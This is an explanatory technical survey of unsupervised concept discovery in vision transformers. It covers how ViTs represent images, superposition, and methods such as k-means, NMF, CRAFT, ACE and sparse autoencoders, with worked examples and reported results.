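# Unsupervised discovery of human-interpretable concepts in vision transformers

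## How vision transformers store what they see

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image or a video into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers in which the patches exchange information. Training sets the network's millions of parameters, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the lists should mean. Unsupervised concept discovery searches these numbers, without labelled examples, for patterns that a person can recognise, such as "dog's ear" or "object boundary". It is a branch of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Researchers use it to find out what evidence a model relies on, including shortcuts and biases that an accuracy score would not reveal.

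Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They used image patches in place of words as input to the transformer, which until then had been used mostly for text.

### One image, layer by layer

ViT-Base is the smallest of the three original vision transformers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it divides a 224 by 224 colour image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector of fixed width, called a token. The width is also 768 in ViT-Base, but 1,024 in ViT-Large. The model adds one extra token at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197. This CLS token (short for "class") starts from a learned vector rather than a patch and ends up as a summary of the whole image.

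Attention on its own treats the tokens as an unordered set, so the model adds a learned position embedding to each one. These embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, but by the end neighbouring patches have similar embeddings. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained linear decoders to recover each token's place in the image from the activations of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. The decoders worked almost perfectly up to the eighth of its twelve layers. After that, the exact position becomes harder to recover, and roughly two dimensions' worth of positional information remains. A group of similar tokens may therefore share a location rather than any content.

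Each of ViT-Base's twelve layers has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, three learned linear maps turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key measures how well the two match. The model divides these scores by a constant and passes them through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

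weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of ( *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √64 )

Token *i* then receives the average of all the values, weighted by these numbers. ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. Each head has its own maps and works with vectors of width 64 (hence the constant). A further linear map merges the twelve results. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their attention over most of the image while others attend mostly to nearby patches, and that the average attention distance grows with depth. So a token from the middle of the network may contain information from anywhere in the picture, not just from its own patch.

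The feed-forward step, also called the MLP, handles each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and moves most negative ones towards zero, and maps the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate units are neurons in the strict sense. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a language model as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the token, and the same algebra holds for images. Each neuron therefore has an input pattern that activates it and an output vector that it adds to the token.

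Neither step overwrites the token. With LN for a normalisation that rescales each token to a standard range, one layer computes

*z*′ = *z* + Attention(LN(*z*))

*z*ₙₑₓₜ = *z*′ + MLP(LN(*z*′))

After twelve layers, a token's vector is its starting vector plus twenty-four contributions, two from each layer. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A classifier then takes the final CLS token as input, and in some models also the average of the patch tokens.

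Some models have extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied has 261 tokens: 256 for patches, the CLS token, and four "registers", where the model can store information about the whole image. Of the 32,000 features they extracted, hundreds fire only on the registers and one fires only on the CLS token. The register-only features respond to things like lighting, motion blur and lens distortion.

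In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) calculate that a base-sized model turns a 224 by 224 image into 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, the same as the number of colour values in the image. The size of a layer therefore doesn't force the model to discard detail, and how much it keeps depends on its training. When they trained a second network to rebuild images from these numbers, it did better with SigLIP2, whose training includes filling in masked parts of images, than with the similar SigLIP, which was trained only to match images with text.

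### From images to video

In video, a token can cover a patch in a single frame or the same patch over two or more consecutive frames, and its position embedding has to encode time as well as location. At the resolution above, eight frames give 8 × 196 = 1,568 one-frame tokens, and sixteen frames give the same number of two-frame tokens. The number of frames per token affects how early the model can process motion. The first linear map can already compute a difference between the two frames inside a two-frame token, but if each token covers one frame, the model can't compare frames until attention brings in information from another frame.

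Attention compares every token with every other, so 1,568 tokens require about 2.5 million comparisons per head, 64 times as many as for one image. Some video models make all of these comparisons, and others restrict which tokens can attend to which.

Five models come up repeatedly in this research:

- DINOv2 (Meta, 2023) is an image model that learned from 142 million unlabelled pictures. One copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy that receives a different view of the same picture.
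- CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) learned from pictures and captions on the internet, by picking out the caption that belongs to each picture.
- VideoMAE (2022) learned to rebuild the missing pixels of video clips after its designers had masked about 90 per cent of each clip. It uses two-frame tokens.
- V-JEPA 2 (Meta, 2025) also learned by filling gaps in video with two-frame tokens, but it predicts an internal representation of the missing part and never the pixels.
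- TimeSformer (Facebook AI, 2021) learned from clips with action labels. Its tokens cover one frame, and it splits attention in two: each token first attends to the same place in other frames, then to the other places in its own frame.

A model's training task affects what it stores. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared four image models that had the same architecture but were trained differently. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the neurons they could reliably label represented activities such as "golf" or "cooking", a far larger share than in most of the other models. They suggest this is because CLIP was trained on captions, which often mention what people are doing.

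### Why one neuron is often a poor unit of meaning

The obvious way to interpret such a network is to take each neuron, collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This often works, but the best-known failure is a neuron in Inception v1, an older image network without attention, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) cites this neuron as its example from vision. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic. Dorszewski and colleagues cite a user study by the makers of their labelling tool in which 20 to 30 per cent of neurons had no simple label. That figure is only a rough guide to polysemanticity, because a neuron can have a single meaning that is hard to express in a word.

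The usual explanation is superposition. If there are more properties worth representing than there are dimensions, a network can store them as overlapping directions instead of reserving one coordinate for each. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Foliage | −1 | 0 |
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
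| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |

An image with only a cat face produces the activation (0.5, 0.87). Each feature is read back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which gives 1 for cat face and −0.5 for each of the other two. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the features exactly. But the first coordinate is 0.5 for both a cat face and a car front, so anyone who looks at that neuron alone concludes that it makes no sense.

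Features interfere with each other when they occur together. A cat in front of a car gives (1, 0), from which both features read as 0.5, half their true strength. Adding foliage makes the sum (0, 0), so all three read as 0. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at the same time.

The linear representation hypothesis is this picture on a large scale. In Fel and colleagues' statement of it, an activation *a* with *d* numbers satisfies the hypothesis if *a* = *Dz*, where *D* is a dictionary of *c* directions of length one and *z* lists how strongly each is present. There are three conditions:

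- *c* is much larger than *d*, so the dictionary has far more directions than the layer has dimensions;
- any two directions are nearly perpendicular, meaning that their dot product stays below some small number in absolute value;
- only a few entries of *z* differ from zero.

The toy example fails the second condition badly, since its directions overlap by 0.5. High-dimensional spaces have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions. Fel and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to spread 32,000 directions as widely as possible in DINOv2's 768 dimensions, and the largest overlap was 0.066, which keeps every pair within about four degrees of perpendicular. If the hypothesis is true, finding concepts means recovering *D* and *z* from *a* alone. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) bases the advice in its title on experiments with language models.

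In late 2026 Cammarata challenged the case against neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its standard examples, including one that Cammarata had helped to find in 2019. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret. After retraining the network with newer architectural components, at the same size and on the same data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In Cammarata's account, when a network has too few neurons, each one responds to a broader category rather than to a mix of unrelated things. Such a network has one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network has several for different kinds of car.

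Work on language models suggests the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, say that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Part of the earlier confusion may come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of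 the time or less.

None of these experiments used a vision transformer, so their results may not hold for images. They also concern the hidden units of the feed-forward step, whereas researchers studying vision transformers often mean something else by "neuron". Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the 768 outputs of that step. Fel and colleagues found that their learned directions spread over many coordinates of the residual stream instead of lining up with single ones. The difference is important because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which favours aligning meanings with hidden units during training. No such function acts on the single coordinates of the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects a typical transformer to have something like superposition in the residual stream but none in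 the hidden units. If that carries over to vision, Cammarata and Fel and colleagues could both be right about the numbers they looked at.

### What counts as a concept

In this field, a "concept" is a group of activations, or a feature, that someone proposes, possibly wrongly, as standing for something a person can recognise. Fel and colleagues use the word for all 32,000 entries in their dictionary, though nobody could have checked each one by eye first.

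Discovery methods also differ in what they group. The activations of one layer can be arranged in a table with a row for every token and a column for every coordinate. For a thousand images passed through ViT-Base, the residual stream gives 196,000 rows of patch tokens and 768 columns. One family of methods groups rows into sets of image locations, such as all the patches that show a dog's ear. For video, these methods may first merge rows into regions that persist over several frames. Another family groups columns, usually those of hidden neurons, that respond to the same things. A third family learns new columns, called features. Each feature is a direction that mixes many of the original coordinates, and every token gets a short list of the features present in it.

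A concept named "ear" means something different depending on whether it is a group of rows, a learned feature or a group of neurons. Suppose a patch shows a brown, furry ear. A method that sorts each row into a single group has to put the patch with the ears, the brown things or the fur. Learned features can represent all three at once. The label "ear" on a group of neurons doesn't directly describe this patch, so someone has to check whether those neurons fire on it.

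### From chosen concepts to discovered ones

The first systematic methods started with concepts that people had chosen. Network Dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, used about 63,000 images in which annotators had marked more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit of a network, the method found the image areas where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the areas marked for each concept. The score was their overlap divided by the area that either covered. A unit that scored above 0.04 for a concept counted as a detector for it.

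TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), by Been Kim and colleagues in 2018, replaced the pixel masks with example images. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect striped pictures and random ones, then train a linear classifier to distinguish their activations at some layer. The vector for "striped" is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. For each zebra picture, they then compute whether moving the activations slightly along this vector would raise the network's zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

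From 2019 on, researchers began to reverse the order by clustering or factorising the activations first and naming the results afterwards. This saves labelling, but more importantly, it can find concepts that hardly anyone would think to list, such as "the area around a rabbit, but only if there is a rabbit". Fel and colleagues found features of this kind among the three most important for several animal classes. These features fire on the animal's surroundings but not on the animal itself, and they stop firing when the animal is masked.

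The drawbacks of working without labels are less visible. A clustering algorithm set to find fifty groups returns fifty, whether or not the activations contain any, whereas Network Dissection finds no stripe detector if no unit overlaps with the labeled stripes. The researcher also chooses the layer, the images and the number of groups, with no labels to show whether a different choice would have been better. TCAV can test for stripes directly, but an unsupervised method may never produce a stripe concept, even if the model uses stripes. Finally, someone has to look at the top images in each group and decide what they have in common, so human expectations still affect how the concepts are interpreted.

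## Grouping image patches with k-means and matrix factorisation

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the best-known early method for finding concepts without labels. Most later methods follow the same steps. Researchers run many images through a network, record its activations at one layer and decide which image regions to treat as separate items. An algorithm then groups items with similar activations, and the researchers look for what the members of each group have in common.

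### Choosing the regions

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture instead of using attention. The network had been trained to sort photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset. For each of 100 classes, they took 50 training images and cut them into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar colour. They cut each image three times, into about 80, 50 and 15 pieces, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects, which gave roughly 7,250 pieces per class. They enlarged each piece to the network's input size, padded it with grey, and recorded the network's activations at a late layer. They then used k-means to group the pieces into 25 clusters.

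The researchers kept only the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each cluster, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remained. They also dropped clusters that were small or came from only a few images, since a patch of grass in one photograph is little evidence of what police vans generally look like. The remaining clusters were easy to recognise. Thirty participants asked to pick the odd one out of six images were right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts. This is a good result for the cleaned clusters, but the test did not cover the six-sevenths of the pieces that had been removed. The clusters also revealed a shortcut. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers checked contained a jersey.

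The grey padding is a weak point, because the network was never trained on such images and may react to the padding itself. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead used random crops, enlarged to the input size. Networks are often trained on crops, so these images are closer to their training data. *CRAFT* also selected images by the model's prediction rather than by the true label, to include the model's mistakes. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two concepts that contributed most were dirt and the ski pants that people wear to clear snow.

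This step takes almost no extra computation in a vision transformer, because a single pass through the network produces one vector, the patch token, for each location. However, a token, unlike a crop, may carry information from outside its own patch.

### One formula, several sets of constraints

Let *A* be the table of activations, with *n* rows (one per crop or token) and *p* columns. Every grouping method here approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones:

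*A* ≈ *ZD*

The dictionary *D* has *k* rows, one atom per concept. The table *Z* has *n* rows and *k* columns. Each row of *Z* is the code of one item and lists how much of each atom the item contains. This is the equation *a* = *Dz* from the linear representation hypothesis, with the vectors written as rows. Here, though, *k* is usually much smaller than *p*.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, pointed out that the existing methods all minimise the same quantity, the sum of squared differences between *A* and *ZD*. They differ only in what they allow *Z* and *D* to be:

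- In k-means, each row of *Z* has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. Every item belongs to exactly one concept, and the atoms are the cluster averages, or centroids.
- In principal component analysis (PCA), the atoms have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The codes can be positive or negative.
- In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), neither *Z* nor *D* may contain a negative number. An item can contain several concepts, but one concept can never cancel another.

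Sparse autoencoders fit the same formula with yet another constraint, a limit on how many entries of each code may differ from zero.

K-means starts from *k* provisional centroids. It assigns each item to the nearest one, replaces each centroid with the average of its items, and repeats both steps until no item changes cluster. NMF also alternates between two steps, finding the best non-negative *Z* with *D* fixed, then the best non-negative *D* with *Z* fixed. Each step is an easy least-squares problem. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best solution, and the result can depend on the starting point.

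### Five patches worked by hand

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, the first responding to fur and the second to grass. Five patches have the activations (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The last patch shows the edge of a dog against a lawn.

Suppose k-means starts with two centroids, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). It assigns the first two patches to the fur cluster and the next two to the grass cluster. The last patch is equally far from both centroids, but k-means must assign it to one of them. If it goes to fur, the fur centroid moves to (0.8, 0.2) and the grass centroid to (0.05, 0.95). The mixed patch is now closer to the fur centroid, so it stays there and the algorithm stops with a squared error of 0.29. Assigning the patch to grass instead would give the same error. The data therefore don't favour either assignment, but the position of the "fur" centroid depends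 on which one is chosen.

NMF with two atoms gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mixed patch then has the code (0.5, 0.5), and the reconstruction error is zero.

PCA normally starts by subtracting the average, which here is (0.5, 0.5). All five patches lie on one line, so a single component reconstructs them perfectly, with fur at the positive end and grass at the negative end. The mixed patch gets a code of 0, the same code an average patch with nothing particular in it would get.

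| Patch | k-means code | NMF code | PCA code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.57 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.71 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.57 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The example favours NMF because it includes one patch of pure fur and one of pure grass. Without those two patches, NMF would have no unique solution, because the atoms (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would reconstruct the other three patches perfectly, but so would (1, 0) and (0, 1) and many pairs in between. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in CRAFT and report that their results varied little between runs, though they can offer no guarantee.

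### How the three compare on real networks

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared all three methods on the penultimate layers of three convolutional networks, using ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for one of the networks, ResNet50. Instability measures how much the atoms change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in the codes | Instability |
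|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The other two networks gave the same ranking on all three measures. PCA necessarily has the best reconstruction, since no other product of two tables this size can have a lower squared error. But its codes contain no zeros, so every concept is present to some degree in every image, and its atoms change a lot from one subset to the next. It also captures variation, so it can miss a concept that hardly varies. For example, if every photograph in the dog class shows a dog's head, the head may not appear among the components. NMF is almost as accurate as PCA and much more stable, which is why the researchers preferred it. However, none of these networks was a vision transformer.

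CRAFT uses NMF and adds a way to split concepts that are too broad. The late layers of a classifier tend to merge things it doesn't need to distinguish. When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, who had to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept. With the finer concepts, accuracy rose from 61 to 67 per cent among the non-experts, which is probably a real improvement, and from 70 to 75 per cent among the experts, which could be chance.

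Another experiment tested whether the concepts help people predict a model's answers on new images. One model distinguished huskies from wolves and had a bias for participants to discover. By the third session, participants with CRAFT explanations predicted its answers correctly 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for ACE and 62.9 per cent with no explanation. On a harder task, explaining why a model confused two species of fox, CRAFT users scored 49.4 per cent, below the 58.8 per cent scored by people with no explanation.

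### Negative activations and convex NMF

CRAFT assumes that no activation is negative, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) keeps this assumption in its account of the method. The assumption holds for layers that end in ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but not for vision transformers. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, attribute the problem to GELU, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward step, which lets small negative values through. But researchers mostly group tokens or attention keys, and these come from sums and linear maps, which produce large negative values as easily as positive ones.

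If we subtract 0.2 from every number in the five-patch example, the patches become (0.8, −0.2), (0.7, −0.1), (−0.2, 0.8), (−0.1, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.3). Their arrangement is the same, but a product of non-negative tables can't contain negative numbers, so NMF can at best replace them with zeros. The error is small here, but in the toy example of superposition, where foliage had the direction (−1, 0), NMF would reconstruct foliage as (0, 0) and lose it completely.

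Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, proposed two ways around this. The simpler one, semi-NMF, keeps the codes non-negative but lets the atoms take any sign. They derived it from k-means, whose centroids can have negative entries, by letting cluster membership be any non-negative number instead of 0 or 1.

Convex NMF also requires each atom to be a weighted average of actual data points. With items as rows, this means

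*D* = *WA*, so that *A* ≈ *ZWA*, with *Z* ≥ 0 and *W* ≥ 0

Here *W* has *k* rows and *n* columns, and each row contains the weights for one atom, which add up to one. (Ding and colleagues store data points as columns, so they write the atoms as *F* = *XW*.) In the shifted example, *W* can put all the weight for the first atom on the first patch and all the weight for the second on the third patch. The atoms are then (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.8), and the mixed patch is half of each again:

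0.5 × (0.8, −0.2) + 0.5 × (−0.2, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.3)

The reconstruction is exact and the codes are the same as before the shift.

The extra requirement makes the atoms easier to interpret, since one can list the patches that an atom averages. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with seven data points of mixed sign that fall into two clusters. The convex NMF atoms were 0.08 from the k-means centroids, while the semi-NMF atoms were 0.53 away. Convex NMF had a slightly larger reconstruction error, 0.309 against 0.279. The requirement also limits concept discovery, because an average of patches can't be purer than the purest patch. If grass never appears without some soil, the atom for grass will include soil.

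Kowal and colleagues use convex NMF to group regions of video, but the matrix shapes printed in their paper don't match this form. Their data table has one row per region and one column per coordinate, whereas Ding and colleagues put the data points in the columns. Both papers multiply the data on the right by the weights, so Kowal and colleagues' equation, read literally, averages coordinates instead of regions. It also forces the concept vectors to be non-negative, which would bring back the original problem. The most likely explanation is a missing transpose, and anyone who implements the method should start from the 2008 formula.

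### How many concepts

All of these methods need a value for *k* before they start. ACE used 25 clusters per class. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to 10. Two common rules estimate *k* from the data.

The elbow method runs k-means for several values of *k* and plots the squared error. The error shrinks as *k* grows, and the method chooses the *k* where the curve bends, beyond which more clusters bring little improvement. For the original five patches, the lowest possible errors with one to five clusters are 1.64, 0.29, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Most of the drop comes with the second cluster, but the third removes nearly all of the remaining error, so either two or three clusters would be a reasonable choice.

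The silhouette score compares two distances for each item: *a*, its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b*, its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its value is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the item sits well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it lies on a border. The rule is to choose the *k* with the highest average score. For the five patches, two clusters give an average of 0.624 and three give 0.620 (scoring a cluster with one member as 0, as is usual), so this rule hardly helps either. Both rules are hard to apply here because of the mixed patch, a kind that is common in real images. It either makes one of the two clusters less uniform or becomes a third "concept" of its own.

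If *k* is too small, unrelated things share a cluster, and the person naming it will either find it meaningless or name only the part that is easiest to see. If *k* is too large, one concept is split across several clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues found three ocean concepts of similar importance for one class: wavy, calm and shiny water. They couldn't tell whether the network treats these as different or the clustering had split a single concept. Duplicates also distort tests of importance, because removing one ocean cluster may change little while the other two remain.

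Running the method separately for each class partly hides the issue. Twenty-five concepts may be enough for the police van class, but a thousand classes would produce up to 25,000 concepts, and the procedure does not link the grass concept found for one class to the grass concept found for another.

### K-means on vision transformers

In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021), Amir and colleagues applied plain k-means to the attention keys of image patches in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They pooled the keys from all the images in a set, clustered them, and kept the clusters that received a lot of attention from the CLS token in most of the images. This separated the objects from the background. A second round of k-means on the object patches divided the objects into parts. They used the elbow method to choose the number of clusters in the first round, and set it to the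 number of parts they wanted in the second.

When set to find ten parts, the method found ears, foreheads and whiskers across 1,500 photographs of different animals' faces. Whether this works depends on how the model was trained. In DINO, the keys for a body part lay close together across five kinds of animal. In a transformer of the same design trained on class labels, the keys grouped by animal rather than by body part.

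The concepts found also depend on which of a layer's vectors go into the table. On forty sets of images of related objects, such as cars, buses and trains, Amir and colleagues measured the overlap between the areas they found and the true object areas. Keys scored 79.5 per cent, queries 72.7, tokens 69.2 and values only 49.2. All four describe the same patches, so a concept missing from the clusters of one may well be present in those of another.

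Their aim was to segment images. In *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) used the same idea to build NAVE, a tool for inspecting models. NAVE can combine several layers by bringing their activations to the same resolution, rescaling them and joining them into one vector per location. K-means then clusters these vectors, giving a map of the image with one colour per cluster.

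To compare training methods, they clustered the last layer's output for one image at a time and checked whether any cluster matched an object that people had marked with a box. An image counted as a success if the cluster's box and the true box scored above 0.5 on the overlap measure that Network Dissection uses. These are the percentages for small vision transformers on VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs:

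| Training | 3 clusters | 5 clusters | 7 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 52.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| DINO | 58.6 | 62.7 | 58.5 |
| DINOv2 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 61.5 |

Boubekki and colleagues base their main comparison on five clusters, and the model trained on labels comes first. With three clusters, DINOv2 is slightly ahead. On COCO20k, another collection of photographs, DINOv2 also leads with five clusters, and all three trained models do best with seven. So the number of clusters and the choice of photographs can change which training method seems to represent objects best, but the trained models beat the untrained one in every comparison.

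The untrained network reaches 45 per cent partly because the test uses the true box to select the cluster whose box fits it best. Under the same rule, superpixels computed from the raw colours, without any network, score 43.1, and a transformer trained on chest X-rays scores 42.8. These baselines are the right comparison for the trained models' scores. Methods that have to choose their own box face a harder task.

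A larger transformer, ViT-Base, also trained on ImageNet labels, scored only 44.1 with five clusters, which remains puzzling. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that it may divide objects into smaller concepts, in which case fewer clusters should help. Using three clusters raises the score only to 49.6, still below that of the small network with random weights.

K-means isn't clearly better than principal component analysis (PCA). In the paper's pictures, adding clusters reveals more of the scene, while adding principal components beyond six changes little. But replacing k-means with PCA in the box test raised the small DINOv2 model's score from 65.9 to 68.8 and lowered the small DINO model's score from 62.7 to 59.0.

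NAVE is perhaps more convincing as a way to spot a damaged model. The researchers added a small black box to every healthy image in a set of chest X-rays, then trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia. When they trained it without random changes to the images, NAVE's clusters no longer separated the lungs from their surroundings but still clearly showed the black box, because the network had learned little besides this shortcut. When they trained it with random changes, the clusters kept more of the anatomy.

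### Splitting directions by clustering

*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues, 2023) combined the two families of methods by first finding perpendicular directions and then using clustering to split the ones that had several meanings. The experiments also used Inception-V3, but the method does not require positive activations.

The first step is a singular value decomposition of the activations, which gives the same directions as PCA if one subtracts the mean first. The second step ranks the directions by how strongly they affect the output for a given class, since a direction along which the activations vary a lot may be irrelevant to the model's answer. In the third step, the researchers collect the images with the highest values along a direction and apply hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest images step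 by step until the remaining groups are further apart than a set threshold. They then run k-means with *k* set to the number of groups left. Finally, they discard outliers and very small clusters and use the centroid of each remaining cluster as a concept vector.

The top direction for "police van" responded to vehicle parts and police lettering, but also to dogs' fur and paws. Clustering split it into one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur. It split another direction into separate vectors for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Clustering can therefore separate meanings that share a direction, but the new vectors are no longer perpendicular.

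Graziani and colleagues applied the same clustering to single neurons and found that neurons had several clusters far more often than singular directions did. This supports starting from the decomposition rather than from single neurons. The exact counts are less informative because they depend on the threshold, and a stricter threshold would find several "meanings" in almost any neuron or direction.

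Thirty participants identified the image from a different concept with 88 per cent accuracy. To check whether the model uses these directions, the researchers zeroed the weights most closely tied to a class's top five concepts. Accuracy on validation images fell from 76.2 to 67.6 per cent, compared with 73.4 per cent when they zeroed random weights.

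## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly use k-means and matrix factorisation to look for a few dozen concepts at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that can learn tens of thousands of concepts, far more than the layer has dimensions, and represents each token using a small fraction of them.

SAEs also scale better than NMF. NMF solves an optimisation problem to find the codes, whereas an SAE computes them with one learned formula and trains on small batches. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for 50 passes through ImageNet, each covering more than 250 million DINOv2 tokens. With 2,000 concepts and 90 per cent of the codes at zero, one common type of SAE explained 89.5 per cent of the variance in the activations. Semi-NMF explained 67.4 per cent and convex NMF 55.5 per cent.

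### One token, step by step

Let *a* be the activation of one token. The SAE has *m* units, and each unit has an atom *d*ᵢ in the dictionary. In the basic version, which Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied to image models, the computation is

*h* = *E*(*a* − *b*) + *c*

*z* = ReLU(*h*)

*â* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

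loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The encoder *E* has one row per unit, and each row measures how well the token matches that unit. The vector *b* starts as the average activation, and *c* holds one adjustable offset per unit. ReLU sets negative values to zero, giving the code *z*. The decoder adds up the atoms, each weighted by its value in the code. The loss combines the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty on the total size of the code, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

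Take the layer from the last section, with one coordinate for fur and one for grass, and an SAE with three units. Their atoms are fur (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and water (−0.6, −0.8). Let each encoder row equal the unit's atom, let *b* be zero, and let every offset be −0.1. A patch with the activation (0.8, 0.3) gives:

| Unit | Dot product with the patch | After the offset | Code | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
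| Fur | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.7, 0) |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0, 0.2) |
| Water | −0.72 | −0.82 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (0.7, 0.2), with a squared error of 0.02. If *λ* is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the loss is 0.20. Offsets of zero would give a perfect reconstruction but a loss of 0.22. Training therefore favours codes that understate every feature, an effect known as shrinkage.

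Gradient descent adjusts *E*, *b*, *c* and the atoms over millions of tokens. Stevens and colleagues rescale each atom to length one after every update. Otherwise training could double the atoms' lengths and halve the codes, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose we remove the offsets and the penalty, and keep only the unit with the largest value active. The SAE then encodes the patch as 0.8 of fur and drops the grass, leaving a squared error of 0.09. Each token now belongs to a single atom, much as in k-means, but k-means fixes the code at 1, while the SAE can scale it, so faint and strong fur share an atom. With two active units, the SAE encodes the patch as both fur and grass and reconstructs it exactly.

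### How features go wrong

The loss rewards short descriptions, which may not divide an image the way a person would. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three resulting failures.

In feature splitting, several units each represent part of what a person would call one concept. For example, a bird's striped belly may activate one unit for stripes and another for the belly region. Neither unit matches "striped belly" well, although together they describe it.

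Feature composition is the opposite, where one unit merges concepts that often occur together. For example, a patch at the edge of a dog on a lawn might have the activation (0.5, 0.5). Representing it with separate fur and grass units takes a total code of 1, while a single unit with direction (0.71, 0.71) takes only 0.71. If most of the dogs in the training images stand on grass, the SAE may therefore learn a single "dog on lawn" unit.

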